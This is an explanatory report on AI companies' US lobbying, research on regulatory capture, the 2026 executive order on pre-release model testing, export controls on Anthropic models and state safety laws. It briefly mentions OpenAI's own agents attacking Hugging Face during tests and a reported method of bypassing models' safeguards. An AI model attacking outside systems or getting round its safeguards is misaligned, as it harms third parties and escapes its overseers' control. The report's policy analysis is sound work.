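Government testers still rely on companies to invite them, and AI companies are spending more each quarter to influence any law that would change this. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each spent more on US federal lobbying than in any earlier quarter. Their filings list the totals and the subjects raised, but not what the companies asked for or whether they got it. Researchers have looked for industry influence in interviews, news reports, Senate hearings and public comments, but none has measured whether it changed the date of a rule.

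### How companies reach the people who write rules

In registered lobbying, a company's employees or hired firms contact legislators and officials about particular bills and decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 for the next quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. These companies also lobby on tax, privacy and trade, so the counts don't show how many of the lobbyists work on AI safety.

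A company can also work through a trade group, which may take a blunter position than its members would take under their own names. Some groups avoid lobbying in the legal sense. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, but the forum did not plan to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Such a group can still explain to officials how its members test their models, and officials may then base a rule on those practices.

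Other contact happens in public. Companies send written comments, as anyone can, when an agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Their executives also testify before congressional committees, but only when a committee invites them.

Hiring former officials gives a company people who know how a government makes decisions and whom to call. OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser and shareholder at the French developer Mistral.

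Funding research is a slower way to gain influence. A company might pay for a doctoral programme, a joint grant or a professor's second job, and the researchers come to depend on it for money, data or computing power. They may then avoid projects that would annoy the company, even if nobody asks them to. But funding doesn't determine what researchers conclude. Large technology companies sponsor the conferences where Birhane et al. and Wei et al. published papers on industry influence that are critical of the industry.

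Companies often use all these routes to argue that regulation stifles innovation. This can be true, for example when a test delays a harmless model for months. But officials who accept the argument before discussing a particular rule will start by asking how little regulation is enough, and may never ask which test would catch a dangerous model.

### What the lobbying totals show

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. Three years later it spent about 40 times as much. The table gives the 2026 totals reported in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

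| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April–June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July–September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, spent $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter. Older technology companies still spend more, with Apple at $3.1 million in the same quarter and Google regularly over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Even the largest of these sums is small for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking valuations of more than $1 trillion, so they could afford to spend far more on lobbying if they thought it would help.

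Each filing gives one total for the quarter and lists the bills, executive actions and other subjects that the company raised. Anthropic's third-quarter list includes AI provisions in a child safety bill, export controls, the cost of electricity for data centres, and President Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". The company doesn't have to divide its $2.11 million among these subjects or say which side it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject doesn't reveal whether the company supported or opposed a provision.

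OpenAI's filing is more relevant to government testing. The company lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, on frameworks for safety oversight, and on protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. It contacted Congress, the White House and several departments, including the Commerce Department, which houses the US centre. The lobbying is consistent with OpenAI's public support for the centre, but the filing doesn't record what the company asked for.

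Trump signed the renaming order on 29 September, one day before the end of the quarter that Anthropic's filing covers. If the filing is accurate, the company discussed the order with officials either before he signed it or within about a day afterwards. Trump had met technology executives at the White House on the day he signed the order, so the filing may reflect only a conversation there. It is weak evidence that Anthropic knew of the order in advance, and it doesn't indicate whether the company wanted the new name.

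The companies' lobbying totals aren't strictly comparable, because Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at $7.5 million, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributed the gap to the different definitions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the definitions affect how much each company reports, not the sum of the reported amounts.

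Double counting is one possible cause. A company with its own lobbyists has to include in its reported total its payments to outside firms and the share of its trade-group dues that pays for lobbying, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2009). Adding the outside firms' reports to that total counts some money twice. Dues can also distort a single quarter, because a company has to report them when it pays them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Revised Lobbying Disclosure Guidance Now In Effect*. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals rose in each quarter of 2026, so a one-off payment probably doesn't explain the trend.

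These filings leave out part of the industry's spending on influence, including the companies' lobbying in Brussels and contributions to super PACs. One super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million by late 2025, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times analysis that found more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That total includes work on matters such as copyright and data centres, so it doesn't show how much was spent on safety rules.

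Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the United States had light-touch regulation because of the industry's lobbying offensive, according to a summary in the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026). But she also said the industry had resoundingly lost its fight to persuade Congress to block state AI laws, one of its main goals. The Trump administration also had its own reasons for wanting light regulation, so it might have chosen much the same policy with less lobbying.

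The order of events in 2026 also suggests that government action can cause lobbying. In June, the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models. The company spent a record amount on lobbying in Washington that quarter, and even more in the third. By July, rules on the release of new models were among the industry's main lobbying subjects, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Anthropic may have been responding to tougher treatment, even though a chart of spending and regulation might suggest that its lobbying caused that treatment.

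### What experts and news reports say about influence

Since filings don't show the effects of lobbying, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had watched policy being made. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, and included congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Interviewees saw a list of ways industry might influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

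Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all, came up most often in the interviews Wei and colleagues reported, in 15 of 17. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10, and information management, in which companies control what policymakers learn, came up in nine. Influence over the media and officials' tendency to defer to people with high status each came up in seven.

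These numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up and don't measure its strength, so even a channel that all 17 mentioned could still have had no effect. The list may also have prompted interviewees to name channels they would not otherwise have thought of. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies had no chance to dispute the account. Many interviewees worried about industry's influence, but most did not think it had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office, and the same experts might have answered differently in 2026.

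Birhane and colleagues searched news articles for evidence of industry influence on AI rules. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials, threatening to withdraw investment, and exaggerating what AI can do, then marked each of 100 articles for the mechanisms it described. Seventy-five were Reuters reports from three periods between 2023 and 2025, chosen around AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had built while studying the subject.

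The researchers found 249 instances of capture. The most common kinds were framing public debate and avoiding existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Almost half the articles contained an argument that the researchers thought was used to justify capture. The claim that "regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16% of articles, and complaints about red tape in 15%.

The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but 3% of the Reuters reports. Hiring between government and industry appeared in 24% of the collection and 5% of the Reuters reports. The Reuters figures are probably closer to ordinary news coverage, but they don't measure how often lobbying happens, because most of it never becomes news. The sample also included disproportionately many articles whose headlines named a large technology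 company or mentioned regulation.

The marking was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences article by article, which is a reasonable method, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total. Birhane and colleagues wrote that the study did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is also broader than the definition of capture that Wei and colleagues used. For example, a company that breaks a privacy law hasn't necessarily changed the law or weakened the regulator.

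### What happens in hearings and written comments

Hearings and comments leave a full public record, so researchers don't have to rely on memory or on what journalists chose to cover. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified for a total of 15 hours. Leach found that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and used shared stories about progress and American leadership to support some kinds of regulation and to present others as unworkable or even anti-American.

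The study is good evidence of who spoke and how they argued, but weaker evidence of influence, because senators may have invited industry witnesses for their knowledge and then ignored their advice. It covers only one subcommittee, and someone else might group the arguments differently. Witnesses with an industry background may also be critics of the industry. For example, one of the six hearings was about the perspectives of insiders, who can include people who left a company because they disagreed with it.

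Comments on proposed rules show a different pattern. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets on AI at ten US agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, the researchers had 2,664 left. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

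Comments from businesses contained less evidence than comments from most other groups. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society organisations and trade groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Business comments might be expected to contain the most evidence if businesses controlled the information that regulators see. Tran and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture this information.

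This result is harder to interpret because trade groups often represent the same businesses, and they cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. A company could therefore send a short letter about its own experience and leave the legal argument to its trade group. The study also found that 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Ten of these were businesses and 13 were civil society organisations, so the practice isn't limited to industry.

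Citation counts can also mislead because AI companies publish many of their technical reports on their own websites, which the study counted separately from research articles. A business comment that cited a company's detailed safety report could therefore look less scientific than a university comment that cited a minor paper. A company can also include test results in its comment without citing anything. The study shows that businesses cite less evidence, but it doesn't establish whether the information they supply is less useful.

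Older research on US rules in general is divided over whether comments matter. Early studies found little sign that business had outsized influence. Later work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies do respond to comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But recent studies that used computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak links or none.

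### Why the findings can all be true

These studies seem to disagree because they examined different stages of policymaking. Suppose executives tell senators that compulsory safety tests are unworkable, and newspapers repeat the claim. A year later, an agency asks for comments, but only on voluntary guidance. Universities send long, research-heavy submissions on how to write it, while companies send short letters of support. Someone counting citations would find that industry supplied little of the evidence, but an expert who had watched the whole process might say that industry had already averted compulsory tests before the agency asked for comments.

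That example is invented, and nobody has shown that a particular US rule on AI followed this path. But the example shows why the finding on comments can't disprove the experts' view, and why counting witnesses or news stories can't confirm it. Industry may also be strong at one stage and weak at another, since a company can easily get meetings with senators and still fail to change a final text.

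None of the studies measured a change in a rule's date. To do that, a researcher would need to know when a requirement was due to take effect, who asked for a delay and when, and what date the government finally chose. The researcher would also need similar rules that nobody had tried to delay for comparison, since governments postpone rules for many other reasons. Interviews about influence in general and articles marked for types of capture don't provide this information. Many of the dockets in the comment study have not led to a rule, so there is no final text or date to compare with the requests.

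The choice of dockets makes delay even harder to see. Tran and colleagues included only dockets to which the government had responded, for example with a report or guidance, so a proposal that companies had persuaded an agency to drop quietly would not be in the sample. A rule that officials decided not to propose would have no docket. This kind of research could therefore miss nearly all successful lobbying for delay, even if such lobbying were common.

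Companies often call for "evidence-based policymaking", which can mean waiting for more research before making a rule. Tran and colleagues suggested that this demand might be a way to delay regulation, since businesses cited so little evidence in their own comments. This is plausible but unproven. A company may sincerely want better evidence and expect universities or government testers to produce it.

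### Companies that ask for regulation

The two largest independent AI developers have both publicly supported some binding rules. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the government relieve companies of some regulation in return for their cooperation, but in September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic has supported some binding rules for longer. These public positions don't fit the description given by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action. He told reporters that all the money was on the side of having no regulation or accountability.

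Critics can accept that these companies want rules but distrust their reasons. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and of harming start-ups. The argument goes back to the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that established firms may welcome strict regulation because it keeps out new competitors.

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year for tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. The large company might support the law just because it burdens smaller competitors more, even if the tests made nobody safer.

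Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the company had supported an exemption in California's safety law for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a company that wanted to crush them would not support exempting them. It is a less complete answer about larger rivals, because a developer that grows past the limit would face the full cost of compliance while still trying to catch up with the leaders.

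Many proposed AI laws determine which companies they cover by setting a threshold for the model, such as the computing power used to train it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models as the technology advances, and will eventually reach small firms that may be unable to comply. The paper recommends regulating the company instead of the model. A law that covered only companies above a certain revenue could spare start-ups for longer, but it might miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

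A rule can also hurt rivals without mentioning their size. Developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them, and anyone who has such a model can remove its safeguards. A law that required every developer to watch for misuse would therefore be hardest for open-weight developers to comply with. This might suit OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed. But there is also a real safety case for such a law, because the lack of control makes a dangerous open-weight model hard to contain.

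The people who make the charge of capture have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has spoken out against AI regulation, registered to lobby in 2023. It gains if the start-ups it funds face fewer rules. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those that come from companies and seem to serve their interests. The same doubt can apply to an investor such as Sacks. But an accuser's interests don't show that the accusation is wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't show that its case for safety rules is wrong.

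The limited evidence gives more support to the opposite worry, that industry influence will weaken the rules. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, who mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties moved from developers to the businesses that use their models, and higher thresholds that would make a law cover fewer models. But the study excluded people who worked for developers, so it included no founders of small AI companies, who would be the first to notice a barrier. The interviews also predate the recent calls for binding rules by several months or years.

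OpenAI may have changed its position for one or more of three reasons. The July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, may have convinced its leaders that voluntary controls were not enough. After such an embarrassing incident, they may also have expected regulation anyway and wanted a part in writing it. A single national law might also be easier for the company to follow than many state laws.

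The detailed terms a company accepts are a better guide to its position than its public call for regulation. If it accepts outside tests, penalties and an early start date, it is agreeing to rules that would limit it. But a company can support a mandatory law in principle, and in a sense sincerely, while lobbying for years of preparation time or for a definition that leaves out its next model. Its public support would then do little to bring a binding requirement closer.

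### When safety work replaces oversight

Companies can also use safety measures as an argument against regulation. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's 2025 paper *Anti-Regulatory AI* argues that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a developer might publish its test methods and then tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem. Officials without their own methods may adopt the company's, which gives the company a large say in what counts as safe.

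Sacks accused large developers of using safety fears to get strict rules, whereas Yew and Judge think safety work can help companies avoid such rules. A company could do both, by asking for strict rules where it is ahead of its rivals and for voluntary standards elsewhere.

Not all voluntary safety work is a lobbying tactic. Companies have fixed faults that government testers found, though no law required it. Legislators may also learn from voluntary tests which requirements would be practical. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether a company offers a safety measure in place of a law or as a model for one.

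The events of autumn 2026 can be read either way. If Congress treats the voluntary White House accord as a reason to wait, the companies that signed it will have gained time, whether or not that was their purpose. By contrast, Amodei's November proposal to require independent evaluators by law would turn a commitment that Anthropic made voluntarily into a legal duty. Because that duty would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, Sacks could repeat his accusation.

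## How a US pre-release testing order was cancelled, shortened and signed

A leaked draft gives outsiders a rare chance to compare what a government first proposed, what companies wanted changed and what the government adopted. President Trump declined to sign the draft, an executive order on frontier models, on 21 May 2026 and signed a revised version on 2 June. Both versions invited, but did not require, developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. The signed version cut the maximum time the government could have with a model from 90 days to 30. Ten days after the signing, the administration used a separate export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

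### What the May draft offered

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft in full. Most of it dealt with the government's own defences, directing agencies to secure federal networks, hire more cybersecurity specialists and help hospitals, banks and utilities get better tools.

The part on new models gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development counted as a "covered frontier model", a label for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using a classified benchmark. The developer could then give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and would help choose those partners. Under a final clause, nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing or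 preclearance of new models.

Under the draft, the 90 days ended when the trusted partners received the model, not at public release as many news reports said, so the public might have waited longer. But 90 days was a maximum, so a developer could have offered ten days, or none, without breaking any rule.

The Treasury Department had an unusually large role. It would lead a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would find and patch software flaws, and help the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the testing framework. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a technology industry source questioned the Treasury's expertise, since CISA and NIST usually do this work. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* suggested that the Treasury was chosen because banks needed protection and because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had dealt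 with AI developers. The draft did not mention the US centre, which was already testing models under voluntary agreements. It only required agencies to consult the centre's parent, NIST.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) called the plan about as modest as a federal intervention could be. But they acknowledged that developers that took part would release their models later than those that didn't, and that the government's say over trusted partners would let officials favour some companies. They also doubted that the US centre had the staff for 90-day reviews, given that developers had recently released six models in three months.

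The day before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the draft would postpone deciding what to do if a model failed its vetting, a gap that became important in June.

### Why the White House wanted an order

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April prompted work on the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about the model's apparent ability to find software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised similar fears, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

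Trump also faced political pressure to issue an order. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Unnamed officials described three camps within the administration to Politico, whose report IAPP summarised. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, wanted few restrictions, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter ones. Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, favoured a voluntary first look at new models, which was roughly what the draft offered.

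### The cancelled signing

Sacks had left his formal White House post but still advised the president. Earlier that week, three officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, had briefed Sacks on the draft. He indicated that he could accept it but pushed for a shorter window, according to a Washington Post account summarised by Mint.

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. That night, Sacks began to object that a voluntary review might become mandatory, that it could slow even small updates to existing models, and that a future administration could use it as a weapon. Officials replied that minor updates fell outside the process and that a later president wouldn't be bound by the order anyway. They were still arguing late that night about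 how burdensome the order would be.

On Thursday morning Sacks telephoned Trump. A senior White House official said Sacks called without telling anyone, even his own staff, and "derailed" the order. The official and two other people gave this account to Politico (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

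The role of two other men is disputed. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, and from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had helped to persuade Trump. Musk replied that this was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

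The denials contradict the Post but not necessarily Axios, which reported only that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump made his decision on Thursday morning, so they could have spoken to him shortly afterwards. Semafor described another route, in which Musk and others appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Meta's denial covers only when Zuckerberg spoke to Trump, so it doesn't rule out earlier contact between the company and those officials. Musk's denial is broader because he said he didn't know what was in the order, which, if true, makes it very unlikely that he lobbied against its details.

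The cancellation may have had other causes. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend at such short notice. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". An official told Politico, in remarks quoted by The Daily Beast, that the order was postponed rather than cancelled, which proved correct.

### From 90 days to 30

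Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order over the following days. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped them by telling the administration that it could not put off a policy forever while models became more powerful. On Monday 1 June, Sacks dialled in to a White House meeting with Wiles and Bessent. Trump approved a 30-day version that night because he felt enough of the industry accepted it, according to WIRED's sources. He signed it in private the next day.

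The table compares the leaked draft with the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and lists what people had reportedly asked for or objected to.

| Provision | May draft | Reported request or objection | Signed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Some companies wanted 14 days | Up to 30 days |
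| Who decides which models are covered | NSA director | Some industry officials wanted intelligence agencies to lead | NSA director |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Sacks feared that a voluntary scheme would become mandatory | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Treasury's role | Leads the clearinghouse and helps design the framework | An industry source questioned its expertise | Unchanged |
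| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | None reported | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

Only the access period changed in a way that companies had reportedly asked for. It fell by 60 days, about four-fifths of the cut sought by some companies, which wanted a period of 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, wrote in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that this was a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war", since Trump then signed practically the same document.

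A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had also secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one, and that he and a colleague had pushed for the clause on licensing. But the leaked May draft already had both features, so his call on 21 May did not produce them, though he may have won them in earlier negotiations.

The companies may also have helped secure the NSA's role earlier. One person told Politico that industry officials had pushed for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. According to a summary that the White House shared with the industry on 19 May, the NSA would have the final say on which models were covered. It isn't clear whether the industry's request came before that decision, and security officials had their own reasons to want to lead the reviews.

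The shorter window could matter even though participation is voluntary. A White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the May version, which gives some support to Sacks's argument that companies would treat a voluntary review as compulsory. If so, the shorter window would protect them from pressure to wait three months. It would also leave less time for slow work such as uplift studies, although the government could still test a model after its release.

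### Whether lobbying changed the order

Industry pressure probably shortened the window. Three of Politico's sources said companies asked for a shorter one before the cancellation, and the text then moved most of the way towards what they wanted, which satisfies the first two parts of the causal test. WIRED's sources also linked the new length to industry acceptance. However, all the evidence about the private discussions comes from unnamed people.

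The third part of the test, whether another explanation fits as well, is harder to apply. The White House was divided, and 30 days may have been a compromise between Sacks and the officials who wanted a longer review. Those officials may also have decided a month was long enough to check a model's cyber abilities. But neither possibility rules out lobbying, because Sacks was passing on companies' objections as well as his own.

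The evidence that Sacks caused the cancellation is fairly good. Three people described his objections, the decision followed within hours, and Trump gave reporters the same argument about China. But at least one of the three was a White House official who may have wanted to blame an outsider for an embarrassing day. Trump already disliked regulation, so Sacks may only have confirmed what he was inclined to do. The evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg caused it is weaker because the order of events is disputed. If they called after the decision, their calls could not have caused it.

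Companies also seem to have helped get the order signed. OpenAI supported the outline of the May draft, and Anthropic publicly welcomed the final order. The executives who told the White House that it could not wait forever were lobbying for a policy. Bessent had a separate reason to want one. WIRED reported that talks with China about a similar framework had been on hold while the administration settled its own position.

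Cancelling the 21 May signing delayed the voluntary framework's deadline by only 12 days, from 20 July to 1 August. The government had no finished framework when it acted against Anthropic on 12 June, and it would not have had one under the original timetable either.

### Export controls on Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a government licence before any foreign national, even a foreign employee of Anthropic in the United States, could use the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

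Another company may have prompted this. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that a US company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. A company could report such a flaw out of real concern, to hurt a competitor, or both. Whatever the motive, one firm's private contact with officials came before a severe restriction on another.

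Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It also said the US government and the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic obviously wanted its products back on sale, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check either side's account.

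The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

This licence requirement came ten days after the order. The order provides only that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The Commerce Department could therefore rely on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without contradicting the order. Sacks overstated the licensing clause when he praised the order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, in a post quoted by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*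 (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to steps that would make Fable's cyber abilities harder to misuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic's representatives had spent much of June meeting officials in Washington, and that it was unclear how much competitive pressure had influenced the decision. Because Lutnick withdrew the directive after 18 days, a court may never decide whether he had the power to issue it.

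### A request that OpenAI accepted

The administration treated OpenAI more gently. In late June, Cairncross' and Kratsios' offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

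OpenAI agreed but objected in public. In its launch announcement, it said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had no problem with extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers", teiss reported. OpenAI could legally have refused, but that would have been risky because the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier.

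The process resembled the framework that agencies had not yet finished. OpenAI showed the government what the model could do, gave it the names of the first users and held back the wider release. The US centre, which the June order did not mention, did the testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. By 8 July, the administration had lifted the restriction, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

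### Why general rules failed and individual restrictions did not

Within six weeks, the administration had shut down two Anthropic models and worked with OpenAI to choose the first users of a third model, even though it would not require any developer to submit a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the directive a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier hands-off approach to AI model exports. It also reported speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute may have affected how harshly they acted, but it doesn't explain the restriction on OpenAI.

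The policy may seem inconsistent partly because several officials were pursuing different policies. Lutnick signed the directive, Cairncross' and Kratsios' offices made the request to OpenAI, and Sacks argued against the May draft.

A general rule gives every developer a reason to lobby against it at the same time, and the companies can present their case as a defence of American innovation. Competitors have little reason to object to an order against one company, since they may gain its customers. An official who wants to restrain a dangerous model may therefore find it easier to act against one company than to write a rule for all of them.

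Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that opponents of an orderly vetting process would end up with improvised decisions made in a panic, and the events of June look much like that. Yet the order they wanted would not have prevented the directive, because it had no provision for a model that failed its tests and did not change the government's export powers.

A law could address both problems by setting out when the government may block a model and how a company can appeal. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. The company had an obvious interest in clear procedures, since it had just been required to withdraw two of its most powerful models, but the power it asked for could also be used against it.

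### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The framework was due on 1 August. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned that the framework might miss important models if big developers declined to join, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or reviews were too short. The order provided no new money and left agencies to define covered models. The administration had still not published the finished text in September, so outsiders could not check whether companies had won further changes, such as a shorter review or a narrower definition.

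In May, an industry source asked Axios whether a company that gave Washington a model for up to 90 days could also share it with allies for their own tests. The signed order shortened the possible wait but did not say whether companies could share models with allies during it. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had finished with them.

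By then, accidents with AI agents had changed the argument about regulation. The order dealt mainly with what people could do with a model's cyber abilities, but the July attack on Hugging Face was carried out by OpenAI's own agents during the company's tests. The attack weakened one of Sacks's main objections, that companies were already cooperating and the government had no need to review their models, because a company can cooperate fully and still lose control of a system before any government tester sees it.

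In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to slow development. On 29 September Trump and six companies instead signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The sequence suggests that the summer's incidents made some response politically necessary, but it doesn't explain why the response was voluntary. The companies may have hoped to avoid a stricter law, or Trump may have refused to go further, as he had in May.

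Ignoring the accord breaks no law, and the accord gives officials no power to fine a company or stop a release. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and did not. Such a case would punish the false claim rather than the missing safety control. Officials could also threaten a company with export controls or the loss of federal contracts, but they had those powers before anyone signed.

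The October practices for incidents with AI agents were also voluntary, and Trump's new Super Intelligence Force was set up to coordinate federal efforts rather than license models. At the start of December, federal law still did not require a developer to submit a new model for testing, and the export directive remained the harshest step the government had taken against one.

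## How campaign money and federal preemption affect US state safety laws

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois each had one with binding requirements. Opponents of these laws have lobbied governors, asked the federal government to override the states, and spent tens of millions of dollars on elections to Congress, which would have to pass any override. They have had some success lobbying governors and much less with the other two approaches.

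### Why the first binding rules came from states

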